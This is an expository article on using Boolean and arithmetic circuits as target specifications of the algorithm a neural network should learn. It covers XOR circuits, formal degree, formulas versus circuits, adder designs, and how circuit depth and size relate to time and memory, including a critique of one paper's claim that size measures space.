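# Boolean and arithmetic circuits as specifications of the algorithm a neural network should learn

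## Functions, algorithms and the two meanings of "circuit"

In theoretical computer science, a circuit is a graph of elementary operations in which the results of some operations are the inputs to others. A Boolean circuit applies logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT to bits, and an arithmetic circuit applies addition and multiplication to numbers. Complexity theorists use circuits to measure how much computation a problem requires. Neural network researchers also use circuits to specify exactly which algorithm a network should carry out, and a circuit used this way is a target circuit.

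Such a statement is needed because two programs can give the same answer to every question but reach it by different steps, so correct answers do not show which steps a program took. The difficulty is greater with neural networks, because their steps are produced by training and nobody writes them down. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, does not ensure that a network has learned an algorithm that generalizes. They note that many reported advances rely on heuristics specific to one task.

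### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. For n = 100, both return 5,050. The first keeps a running total, starting at 1 and adding each number in turn, so it passes through 3, 6, 10 and eventually 4,950. This takes 99 additions. The second uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and computes 101, then 10,100, then 5,050. This takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

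Both programs compute the same function. A function pairs each input with an output but doesn't specify how to compute that output. The textbook chapter *Defining computation* (2019), from *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, informally describes an algorithm as a set of instructions for computing an output from an input by a sequence of elementary steps. An algorithm computes a function if following its instructions gives the function's value for every input.

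Passing tests on some inputs doesn't show that a program computes the right function on every input. A program that stores the answers for n = 1 to 100 in a table and returns 0 for anything larger passes every test up to 100 but computes a different function. Testing larger n would reveal the difference. No test that compares outputs could distinguish the running total from the formula, since their outputs agree everywhere. A tester would have to look inside the program for an intermediate value that the formula produces, such as 10,100 for n = 100.

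An implementation is a concrete realization of an algorithm. A person can carry out the same steps by writing symbols on paper, and a machine can do so by changing the current in its wires. The textbook also gives the example of a protein binding to a strand of DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes computational artifacts as having an abstract side that can be separated from their physical realization. A neural network's implementation is a long series of multiplications and additions on a chip. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in it, but it is hard to tell which algorithm, if any, the network implements.

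### What a circuit fixes

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 when they differ. The textbook builds it from four gates, each a node that applies one operation. The first gate computes AND(a, b), the second negates that result, the third computes OR(a, b), and the fourth applies AND to the outputs of the second and third. For a = 1 and b = 0, the first AND gives 0, its negation gives 1, the OR gives 1, and the output is 1.

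*A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1938) defines the same function differently, with an expression that amounts to "a and not b, or b and not a". As a circuit, this has five gates: two negations, two ANDs and an OR. The table lists the value of every gate in both circuits.

| a, b | AND(a, b) | NOT AND(a, b) | OR(a, b) | NOT a | NOT b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output of both |
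|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Columns two to four give the intermediate values of the textbook's circuit, and the next four give those of Shannon's. The circuits agree on every output, but no column in one group equals a column in the other.

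A circuit can serve as a specification because it determines each intermediate value for each input, and its edges (the connections between gates) determine what that value depends on. In the textbook's circuit, the OR gate depends only on a and b. The circuit does not specify the physical medium or the order of steps that do not depend on each other, so a machine may compute the OR before the first AND, or both at once. Circuits have no loops, so a program that repeats a step 99 times becomes a circuit with 99 copies of that step.

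Whoever writes the specification must also choose a level of detail, because a network could match one description of a computation and not another. For example, an arithmetic circuit can compute 5 + 7 with a single addition gate, while a Boolean circuit can compute it with many gates that work through binary digits and carries.

### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weights are fixed after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with the input. Researchers compare these activations with the gate values of a target circuit.

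A network with two hidden units, p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), can compute XOR as p − 2q. When a = b = 1, p = 2, q = 1 and the output is 0; when exactly one input is 1, p = 1, q = 0 and the output is 1. The unit q equals AND(a, b), a gate in the textbook's circuit. The unit p counts the ones in the input and can reach 2, which no Boolean gate can output. So the network computes XOR exactly but matches neither Boolean circuit gate for gate.

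In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The loss ordinarily depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if their internal steps differ. Such a loss doesn't favor the textbook's circuit for XOR over Shannon's, although other features of the training process may.

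Most networks in research on target circuits are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In each layer, attention first lets every position gather information from other positions. The network computes a score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the vectors of the other positions using these weights. A small network of the kind described above then processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to its input vectors and passes on the sums. In the expression "1 OR 0", for example, attention can carry the two bits to the position of the OR, where the small network can look up the result.

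### Two meanings of "circuit"

Researchers who examine trained networks use "circuit" in a different sense. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. A feature there is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often corresponding to a single unit. "Subnetwork" is a less ambiguous name for this kind of circuit.

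Their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced how units that respond to curves draw on earlier units that respond to lines and simpler curves, and how later layers assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Some of the subnetworks they found compute AND, OR or XOR on visual features, which makes them similar to Boolean circuits. But researchers have to work out what the parts of a trained subnetwork mean and where its boundaries are, whereas the person who writes a target circuit chooses what every gate means before training.

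That work can fail when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They point out that if a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one at a time. Gates do not have this problem. To test their account of the algorithm in the curve-detecting units, the same researchers used it to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and they report that the replacement closely mimicked the original. This is good evidence that they had found a workable algorithm for detecting curves, but weaker evidence that they had found every step of the original. They acknowledge that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

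For arithmetic and logic, a researcher can state the intended steps in advance as a target circuit, then look for a subnetwork that performs them. Nobody has a target circuit for most of what networks do, such as recognizing dogs.

### Two kinds of task

In a fixed-circuit task, the network must compute the function of one given circuit. Shannon's paper ends with a circuit that would suit such a task, an electric adder for binary numbers. The adder works from right to left, and in each column it adds three bits, a digit from each number and a carry. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of these bits are 1. The carry to the next column is 1 if at least two are. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the rightmost column gives 0 and carries 1, the next column does the same, and the result is 100, which is 4.

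A network that learns to add two 8-bit numbers receives 16 bits and should imitate the same gates for every input. There are only 65,536 possible inputs, so we could test them all. This would show whether the network computes addition, but not whether it uses carries as Shannon's circuit does.

In a circuit-evaluation task, the network receives a description of a circuit and must compute its value. A typical input, from the 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues, is the expression ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), presented token by token. Both inner expressions evaluate to 1, so the whole expression does too. The vocabulary has only seven tokens (two parentheses, two bits and three operators), but they can form infinitely many expressions, each describing its own circuit. The network must work out from the string which gate feeds which, then apply the gates. Because nobody can test every expression, any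 claim about all of them needs other support, such as a proof about the network's weights.

Whether a longer addition problem needs a larger circuit depends on how much detail the circuit represents. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have used "length generalization" both for adding longer numbers than those seen in training and for adding more of them. If a single gate adds whole numbers, only extra numbers enlarge the circuit, but if the gates work on digits, longer numbers enlarge it too. The paper acknowledges that its arithmetic circuits do not fully capture long addition, which needs further operations such as carrying.

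### Where the framing comes from

Shannon wrote his paper on relays, which are electrically operated switches, while he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave each two-terminal circuit a variable that is 0 when the circuit is closed and 1 when it is open. Two circuits in series conduct only if both are closed, so the combination is 1 if either part is 1, which is logical OR. Parallel connection likewise corresponds to AND. An engineer could therefore write the desired behavior as an equation, simplify it using algebra, and draw the circuit from the result.

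Shannon stressed that the answer was not unique. One of his examples is a relay that should operate when one, three or all four of a group of relays are on. Ordinary simplification gave a circuit with 20 elements, and two other methods reduced this to 15 and then 14. All three circuits would have worked, but he wanted to save hardware. *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* (Bullynck, 2019) corrects the legend that Shannon's paper transformed engineering immediately. Others were also working on switching theory, and at first the algebra helped engineers in only a few situations.

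A threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, is a simplified artificial neuron. With two inputs, each given a weight of 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. In the 1980s complexity theorists began to study circuits of threshold gates as models of neural networks with a limited number of layers, and researchers have since compared circuits with newer network designs. *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026) compares transformers with arithmetic circuits. It adds gates beyond addition and multiplication because those two operations produce only continuous functions, while a transformer can compute discontinuous ones.

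Work of this kind concerns what a network could compute with suitable weights. In a 2024 paper, Ito and colleagues at IBM Research applied the same mathematics to what trained networks learn. A language model's correct answer may be recall, because the problem may have been in the internet text it was trained on, and most reasoning benchmarks have no agreed measure of how hard their problems are. The group proposed using circuit complexity to measure algorithmic generalization, by testing how well a network handles circuits that differ in measurable ways from those it trained on. Researchers can read a circuit's size and depth off its graph and generate as many new problems as they like. By contrast, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

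Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether a circuit's complexity tracks what is difficult for neural networks. They also note that a network given an algebraic expression might factorize it first and then evaluate the shorter form, computing the right value with a circuit that nobody had specified.

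## How gates and edges determine a computation

We need a formal definition of a circuit and a rule for each gate's value before we can say exactly how a network that factorizes an expression differs from the given circuit.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a directed graph without cycles, which means that no path along its edges returns to where it began. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* divides the nodes into inputs, which have no incoming edges, and gates, each labeled AND, OR or NOT. The number of edges entering a gate is its fan-in, which is two for AND and OR and one for NOT. The number of edges leaving it is its fan-out, which is unlimited because any number of later gates can use the same result. At least one gate is also an output. Many authors count the inputs as gates too, so "operation gate" is a less ambiguous name for a node that applies an operation.

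Values are defined recursively. An input's value is the bit we assign to it. An operation gate's value is the result of applying its operation to the values at the start of its incoming edges. Because the circuit has no cycles, following edges backward from any gate always ends at inputs, so every gate has exactly one value for each setting of the inputs.

In practice we evaluate a circuit in topological order, which is any ordering of the nodes in which every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one. This way, each gate's incoming values are ready when we reach it. Every graph without cycles has at least one such ordering. *Lecture 2* (Rao, 2018) writes out a circuit with six inputs and eight gates, using one line per gate. The table adds the values for one setting of the inputs.

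| Gate | Value when x1 to x6 are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|
| y1 = x1 AND x2 | 1 |
| y2 = x3 OR x4 | 0 |
| y3 = NOT x5 | 1 |
| y4 = x5 AND x6 | 0 |
| y5 = y1 OR y2 | 1 |
| y6 = x5 OR y4 | 0 |
| y7 = y5 AND y3 | 1 |
| y8 = y7 OR y6 (output) | 1 |

The left column is a straight-line program, which has no loops or branches and stores the result of one operation on each line. The textbook proves that a circuit with s gates can compute a function if and only if a straight-line program with s lines can. To turn a program into a circuit, we make a gate for each line and connect it to the gates for the lines that last assigned the variables it uses. To turn a circuit into a program, we list the gates in topological order and write a line for each. Each line has the same value as its gate, so the translation preserves the intermediate steps as well as the output.

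Edges show which inputs a value can depend on, but the value may not depend on all of them. In Rao's eight-gate circuit, a path leads from x6 through y4 and y6 to the output. But y6 is x5 OR (x5 AND x6), which equals x5 whatever x6 is. The circuit computes (x1 AND x2) OR x3 OR x4 OR x5, which needs only four gates. A network could learn this function perfectly and ignore x6, so anyone who had chosen Rao's circuit as the target might look for y4 inside the network and not find it.

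The textbook uses "specification" to mean only the function and treats a circuit as one implementation of it, so a target circuit is a specification in a broader sense. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task like adding numbers of any length needs a circuit family, one circuit for each input length.

### Arithmetic circuits and degree

In *Arithmetic Circuits*, Shpilka and Yehudayoff (2010) define an arithmetic circuit as a graph of the same kind over a field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero. The real numbers are a field, and so are 0 and 1 alone if 1 + 1 = 0. Each input gate is either a variable or a constant from the field, and every other gate is a sum gate or a product gate with fan-in two. Subtraction doesn't need its own gate because x − y equals x + (−1)·y.

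In an arithmetic circuit, the recursive rule gives a polynomial at each gate. An input gate computes its own label, a sum gate adds the polynomials of the two gates that feed it, and a product gate multiplies them. Substituting numbers for the variables gives the gate's value. These circuits also correspond to straight-line programs, and *Evaluating Matrix Circuits* (2015) defines an arithmetic circuit by giving each gate a right-hand side, such as B + C or B·C.

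A polynomial can contain more information than the function it computes. Shpilka and Yehudayoff give the example of x² − x over the field with only 0 and 1. It equals 0 for both values of x, so it computes the same function as the constant 0, but it is a different polynomial. Over the real numbers, two different polynomials always differ at some input.

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. For example, x1²x2 + x1 + 1 has degree 3. Bürgisser (2024), in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*, gives a rule for computing a degree from the circuit. A constant has degree 0 and a variable has degree 1. A sum gate has the larger of its two inputs' degrees, and a product gate has their sum.

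The result is the formal degree, which can be higher than the degree of the polynomial. A circuit for (x² + x) + (−1)·x² has formal degree 2, but the squares cancel and leave x, which has degree 1. Ito and colleagues (2024) use the same rule and call the result the degree of the polynomial, which is correct only if the highest terms do not cancel. Conventions for constants also differ. *On fixed-polynomial size circuit lower bounds for uniform polynomials* (2013) gives constants degree 1, so 3·x has formal degree 2. Ito and colleagues give every expression made only of numbers degree 0, however long it is, so degree distinguishes problems only when they contain variables.

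### One polynomial, two circuits

The polynomial (x1 + x2)(x3 + x4) expands to x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 + x2x4. The factorized form is a circuit with two sum gates and one product gate. Its depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output, is 2. The expanded form has four product gates. If one sum gate adds the two products that contain x1, another adds the two that contain x2, and a third adds the results, the circuit has seven gates and a depth of 3. The table lists every gate's value for two inputs.

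| Gate | Value at (1, 2, 3, 4) | Value at (2, 3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized: x1 + x2 | 3 | 5 |
| Factorized: x3 + x4 | 7 | 9 |
| Factorized: output | 21 | 45 |
| Expanded: x1x3 | 3 | 8 |
| Expanded: x1x4 | 4 | 10 |
| Expanded: x2x3 | 6 | 12 |
| Expanded: x2x4 | 8 | 15 |
| Expanded: x1x3 + x1x4 | 7 | 18 |
| Expanded: x2x3 + x2x4 | 14 | 27 |
| Expanded: output | 21 | 45 |

Researchers can use a circuit's intermediate values to test whether the circuit describes what a network does. Ito and colleagues point out that every step through an algebraic circuit gives a verifiable result, and they suggest checking both a language model's answer and the steps it writes out beforehand.

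Only some test inputs distinguish the two circuits by their intermediate values. At (1, 2, 3, 4), the factorized circuit has the intermediate values 3 and 7, but both also occur in the expanded circuit, partly because x1 is 1, so finding them inside a network would not show which circuit it followed. At (2, 3, 4, 5), the two circuits have no intermediate value in common, so finding a 5 and a 9 would be evidence for the factorized one.

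No circuit for this polynomial can be smaller than the factorized one, because, as Bürgisser notes, a polynomial that depends on n variables needs at least n − 1 two-input gates, which is three here. The expanded polynomial does not determine a single circuit, because its four products can be grouped in different ways when they are added. Adding them one at a time gives the partial sums 7, 13 and 21 at (1, 2, 3, 4), and the depth rises to 4. Ito and colleagues (2026) assume that every input expression is fully parenthesized, so that each expression describes one circuit. They also assume that the order of the two operands makes no difference, as with AND, OR, addition and multiplication. For an operation such as subtraction, the circuit would need labels on the incoming edges to show which operand comes first.

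Even the difference in depth between the two circuits depends on the convention for fan-in. *Logic and Computation through the Lens of Semirings* (2025) puts no fixed limit on the fan-in of arithmetic gates. A single gate can then add all four products, so the expanded circuit has five gates and depth 2, the same depth as the factorized one.

Ito and colleagues' 2024 paper describes factorized circuits as shallow and expanded ones as deeper. This is true of the example with two-input gates, but partly factorized forms can be deeper than their expansions. The expression a + x(b + x(c + xd)) needs six gates, and each gate after the first uses the previous gate's output, so the depth is 6. Its expansion, a + bx + cx² + dx³, needs more gates but can have depth 4.

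### Reusing a result

Squaring x repeatedly gives x², then x⁴, and after ten squarings x¹⁰²⁴. Each squaring is one product gate whose two incoming edges come from the same node, so the circuit has ten gates and uses every result except the last one twice. A formula is a circuit in which no operation's result is used twice, so its operation gates form a tree. A formula needs 1,023 gates to compute the same power.

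Bürgisser derives both numbers from the growth of the degree. In a circuit, each gate can at most double the highest degree so far, so s gates reach degree at most 2ˢ, and degree 1,024 takes at least ten gates. In a formula, s two-input gates combine s + 1 inputs, each of degree at most 1. The output's degree cannot exceed the number of inputs, so degree 1,024 takes at least 1,023 gates. Multiplying 1,024 copies of x takes exactly 1,023.

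We can turn any circuit into a formula by computing a shared result again each time a gate needs it. This leaves the depth unchanged but can greatly increase the size. A formula of depth D has at most 2ᴰ − 1 gates, and copying the squaring circuit, which has depth 10, produces a formula that reaches this limit of 1,023. *Logic and Computation through the Lens of Semirings* applies the same copying to circuit families whose depth stays constant as the input grows. For these families, the size of the formulas still grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length if the same is true of the original circuits.

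Reusing results can make Boolean circuits smaller too. The textbook's circuit for the XOR of three bits applies a four-gate XOR circuit to a and b, then applies it again to the result and c, for a total of eight gates. The second copy uses the first copy's result twice, once in an AND and once in an OR, so a formula built this way must include the first copy twice and has twelve gates.

Ito and colleagues (2024) allow an operation gate at most one outgoing edge, so all their circuits are formulas. This suits a task in which the network's input is an expression, because an ordinary expression cannot refer back to an earlier result and must repeat it in full. The rule excludes the ten-gate squaring circuit, and an expression for the same power that used only multiplication would contain x 1,024 times. A network might still evaluate a repeated part of an expression only once and reuse the result.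 It would then be following a circuit with reuse, although the expression described a formula.

They also measure size by the number of edges, as Shpilka and Yehudayoff do, while Bürgisser and the textbook count operation gates. When two edges enter every operation gate, there are exactly twice as many edges as operation gates, so the factorized circuit above has 6 edges and the expanded one has 14. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) defines size as the largest of three counts (inputs, outputs and edges) and limits neither fan-in nor fan-out. Sizes from two papers can be compared only after checking what each paper counts.

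Gunn's circuits describe the individual numerical operations involved in training and using a machine learning model. A network's own arithmetic is therefore already a circuit, if we allow extra gates for operations such as ReLU. A target circuit, which specifies the algorithm the network should learn, is a separate and usually much smaller graph.

### What a circuit leaves open

Gates that don't depend on each other can be evaluated in any order. The factorized circuit above therefore allows two orders, and the expanded circuit, which has seven gates, allows 80. If a network computes x3 + x4 before x1 + x2, or computes both in the same layer, that is not evidence against the factorized circuit.

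A circuit also doesn't specify how its values are encoded. In the textbook's examples, an electronic circuit represents a 1 by a voltage above some level, and a marble computer gives each bit two pipes and represents its value by which pipe the marble rolls through. A network might represent a bit by one activation or by a pattern across many, and a high activation might stand for 0. A researcher therefore has to propose an encoding before comparing activations with gate values.

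Arithmetic circuits also leave out a number's digits, because they treat each number as a single object. At x = 2, the last of the ten squarings produces a 309-digit number but still counts as one gate. Shpilka and Yehudayoff note that a Boolean circuit can work on the bits that represent a number, while an arithmetic circuit cannot. This limits what arithmetic circuits can specify. For example, a Boolean circuit can tell whether a whole number is odd by reading its last binary digit, but no arithmetic circuit over the real numbers can output 1 for every odd whole number and 0 for every even one, because a polynomial that is 0 at every even number is 0 everywhere.

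Whoever writes a specification must also choose the elementary gates. The textbook and Shannon build XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) allows a gate to apply any function of two bits, so XOR is a single gate with no intermediate values to test.

Some sets of gates cannot compute every Boolean function. A circuit with only AND and OR gates cannot compute XOR, because changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the circuit's output from 1 to 0, as XOR requires when the inputs go from (1, 0) to (1, 1). NAND, which negates the result of AND, can by itself compute every function that AND, OR and NOT can compute together. The textbook shows that replacing those gates with NANDs at most triples the circuit's size. That increase rarely matters to a theorist studying how size grows with the input, but the choice of gates matters to a researcher testing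 a network because different sets of gates produce different intermediate values.

The textbook's NAND circuit for XOR has four gates: u = NAND(a, b), v = NAND(a, u), w = NAND(b, u), and the output NAND(v, w). The gate u equals NOT AND(a, b), which is also a gate in the textbook's other circuit. The gates v and w are the negations of "a and not b" and "b and not a", the two ANDs in Shannon's circuit. If a high activation may stand for either 0 or 1, a network that computes v and w matches the NAND circuit and Shannon's circuit equally well at those two gates. The number of circuits that fit a network's activations therefore depends on which encodings the researcher allows.

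Asking for the smallest circuit does not settle the choice either. If NOT gates are not counted, the textbook's circuit and Shannon's both have three gates, the fewest possible using AND, OR and NOT. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) proves Claus-Peter Schnorr's general result that the XOR of n bits needs at least 3(n − 1) gates under this count.

According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), every circuit that reaches this minimum is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each computing the XOR of two bits or its negation. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) states that such a circuit must also read every input twice. But the tree can have different shapes. For four bits, (a XOR b) XOR (c XOR d) and ((a XOR b) XOR c) XOR d both take nine gates, but only the circuit for the first expression computes c XOR d as an intermediate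 value.

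## What depth and size say about time and memory

The balanced circuit (a XOR b) XOR (c XOR d) and the chain ((a XOR b) XOR c) XOR d have the same number of gates, but the longest path passes through two XOR blocks in the balanced circuit and three in the chain. Hardware with a separate device for every gate therefore finishes the balanced circuit sooner, but a processor that computes one gate at a time needs the same number of steps for both. Binary addition is a better example because its circuits differ in size as well as depth.

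### Two kinds of adder

In Shannon's adder, the circuit for one column is a full adder. It takes the digits a and b and the incoming carry c, and it has five gates if XOR counts as one gate.

| Gate | Value when a, b, c are 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|
| p = a XOR b | 1 |
| g = a AND b | 0 |
| t = p AND c | 1 |
| p XOR c (sum digit) | 0 |
| g OR t (carry to the next column) | 1 |

A full adder built from only AND, OR and NOT gates takes nine gates. The textbook four-gate XOR circuit already computes the AND of its two inputs, so g and t need no extra gates.

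A ripple-carry adder has one such circuit per column, and each passes its carry to the next. The rightmost column receives no carry and needs only p and g, so adding two n-bit numbers takes 5(n − 1) + 2 = 5n − 3 gates. Every p and g has depth 1 because it depends only on input digits. Each column after the first adds an AND and an OR to the carry's path, which gives the last carry a depth of 2n − 1. For 64-bit numbers, this comes to 317 gates and a depth of 127.

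A circuit can avoid waiting for the carry by splitting the numbers in half and adding the left halves twice, once for each possible carry. Once the right halves are added, the circuit selects the correct version. Frandsen's lecture notes, *Combinatorial Complexity Theory* (1996), show that repeating this inside each half reduces the depth to a multiple of log n. But each split replaces one addition with three of half the length, so the size grows roughly as n to the power 1.58.

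Carry-lookahead needs fewer resources. Frandsen sorts the columns into three types by what they do to an incoming carry. Two 0s make the outgoing carry 0, two 1s make it 1, and one of each passes the incoming carry through unchanged. The pair (g, p) encodes these types as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

Two neighboring columns together also clear, set or propagate a carry, so they have a pair of their own. If the left column has the pair (g1, p1) and the right column has (g0, p0), the combined pair is

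(g1 OR (p1 AND g0), p1 AND p0).

A block of two adjacent columns generates a carry if the left column does, or if the right column does and the left one passes it on. The block propagates a carry only if both columns do. Computing both takes three gates and adds two to the depth. The same rule combines longer blocks. It is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result. A circuit can therefore combine columns into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, instead of working from right to left.

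In Frandsen's example, 10011 + 11001, the columns from left to right are set, propagate, clear, propagate and set. The two rightmost columns combine to "set", so the carry into the third column from the right is 1. That column clears it, so the carry into the fourth is 0.

The adder needs the combined pair for every run of columns that starts at the right-hand end, because that pair's g is the carry into the next column. Frandsen's circuit merges neighboring columns, solves the same problem for half as many columns, and then fills in each run of odd length with one extra combination. For n columns, where n is a power of two, this takes 2n − log₂ n − 2 combinations. For 64 columns that is 120 combinations, with ten of them on the longest path.

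We also need 128 gates for the original pairs and 63 for the sum digits, but 63 of the combinations don't need their "propagate" gate, because no later gate uses it. The circuit has 488 gates in total and a depth of 22. A different grouping, with six rounds of 32 combinations, is shallower but larger.

| Adder | Gates | Gates at 64 bits | Depth | Depth at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 5n − 3 | 317 | 2n − 1 | 127 |
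| Lookahead, Frandsen's grouping | 8n − 3 log₂ n − 6 | 488 | 4 log₂ n − 2 | 22 |
| Lookahead, six rounds | 2n + 1.5n log₂ n | 704 | 2 log₂ n + 2 | 14 |

### Many gates at once

If every gate has its own hardware, takes one unit of time and starts as soon as its inputs are ready, then the gates at depth d finish at step d, and the whole circuit takes as many steps as its depth. Size is then the amount of hardware, or equivalently the total work. In the 64-bit ripple-carry adder, 128 gates compute their outputs in the first step. The other 189 take 126 steps, an average of one and a half gates per step, so nearly all the hardware is idle at any given step after the first.

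Gál and Jang's *The Size and Depth of Layered Boolean Circuits* cites a result by Larry Stockmeyer and Uzi Vishkin that relates circuit depth to the running time of a parallel machine whose processors share one memory. Such a machine can run a circuit in time proportional to the circuit's depth. Conversely, if the machine computes a function in t steps, the function has a circuit whose depth is at most proportional to t log m, where m is the largest of t, the number of processors and the input length.

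Most machines have fewer processors than the circuit has gates. Richard Brent showed that k processors need at most depth + size/k steps. The processors can finish all the gates at one depth before starting on the next. A depth with w gates then takes w/k steps, rounded up, which is less than w/k + 1. Adding this up over all depths gives a total of less than size/k + depth.

With five processors, the 488-gate lookahead adder takes at most 119 steps (22 + 488/5, rounded down). The ripple-carry adder takes at least 127 steps however many processors we use, because each gate on its longest path needs the output of the one before it. With one processor, the ripple-carry adder is faster, taking 317 steps while the lookahead adder takes 488.

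No schedule on k processors can take fewer steps than either the depth or size/k, so Brent's bound is at most twice the best possible time. The bound counts only gate computations, not the time processors spend fetching values from each other.

### One gate at a time

The standard model of a sequential computer is the Turing machine, which has a fixed program and one or more tapes divided into cells. In each step, it reads and rewrites the cell under each tape's head, then moves each head by at most one cell.

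A machine that runs for T steps can reach only about T cells of its tape. A circuit can recompute all of them at every step, since a cell's new content depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbors. This takes about T² gates, nearly all of which copy a cell that hasn't changed.

Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, reduced the size to O(T log T), which means at most a constant times T log T. They converted the machine into an oblivious one, whose head positions depend on the step number but not on the input. This lengthens the run from T steps to O(T log T), but each step then needs only a fixed number of gates because the head positions are known in advance.

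*Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) reproduces a shorter proof by Michal Koucký. The proof divides a stretch of t cells, with the head in the middle third, into nine equal blocks. In t/9 steps the head cannot get past a neighboring block, so the circuit moves the head's block and its two neighbors to a fixed place, applies a smaller circuit of the same design to those t/3 cells, and moves the blocks back. Three such rounds simulate t/3 steps. The moves take O(t) gates at each of the roughly log t levels of recursion, for a total of O(t log t).

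Circuit size also gives an upper bound on sequential time. Shalunov explains an algorithm by Nicholas Pippenger that lets a Turing machine evaluate a circuit of size s in O(s log² s) steps. The logarithmic factors arise because the machine cannot directly access distant cells on its tapes and must sort values to bring them to the gates that use them.

A machine runs the same program for inputs of every length, but a circuit family can contain an unrelated circuit for each length. When theorists compare circuits with machines, they therefore often require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single efficient program can generate every circuit in it.

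Depth is the relevant measure for memory. Gál and Jang state a theorem by Allan Borodin that applies when the depth D and the memory M are at least log n. A machine with O(D) bits of memory can compute any function that a uniform circuit family of depth D computes, and a uniform family of depth O(M²) can compute any function that a machine computes with M bits of memory.

To evaluate a circuit with so little memory, the machine starts at the output gate. It evaluates the left operand, stores the resulting bit and then evaluates the right operand, handling each operand in the same way. At any moment it stores its route down from the output, using one bit per gate for "left" or "right", and at most one value for each gate on that route. It doesn't have to store the names of the gates, because it can regenerate any part of a uniform circuit. The memory is therefore proportional to the depth.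 This method takes more time, because the machine recomputes a shared result for every use. It would need 1,023 multiplications for the ten-gate squaring circuit.

The converse relies on counting configurations. A configuration is everything that determines what the machine does next, including its position on the input, which takes log n bits. With M bits of memory there are at most 2 to the power O(M) configurations, and a run that stops cannot visit one twice. The circuit first works out, for every pair of configurations A and B, whether A leads to B in at most one step, then in at most two, four and so on. A leads to B in at most 2k steps if A leads to some configuration C, and C to B, in at most k steps each. So each doubling needs an AND for every C and then a tree of ORs of depth O(M). O(M) doublings are enough to cover the longest run that stops, so the total depth is O(M²).

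A machine with 2²⁰ (about a million) configurations needs 20 doublings, each of depth 21, for a total depth of about 420. Each doubling needs 2⁶⁰ AND gates, so the circuit is shallow but far too large to build.

| Machine | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware for every gate | Running time | Amount of hardware, or total work |
| One processor | Memory that is enough, up to a constant factor | Running time, up to logarithmic factors |

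### Does size measure memory?

Ito and colleagues (2024) state that a circuit's size corresponds to algorithmic space complexity and its depth to time complexity. This is right for parallel hardware if "space" means the number of devices, and it fits their suggestion that depth relates to the number of layers in a transformer and size to how much the transformer processes in parallel. But it is wrong under the usual definition of space complexity, which is the memory a sequential machine uses while it works.

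A program can evaluate a circuit without storing one value per gate, because it can delete each value once the last gate that uses it has run. Circuit size looks like a plausible measure of memory because a simple program computes the gates in topological order and keeps every result. But a program that adds two numbers by the ripple-carry method and writes out each sum digit as it goes has to store only the current carry and the column number. This is true for both 8 and 1,024 columns, although the circuit for 1,024 columns is well over a hundred times larger.

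The discrepancy is especially large for formulas, the only circuits that Ito and colleagues use. We can evaluate a formula by starting with the output gate's operand that contains more inputs, storing its value, and then evaluating the other operand, which contains at most half the inputs. If we do the same at every gate, each stored value at least halves the number of inputs in the part we still have to evaluate, so a formula with N inputs never needs more than 1 + log₂ N stored values. With 1,024 inputs, this is 11 values and a record of the current position, while the size, which Ito and colleagues count in edges, is 2,046.

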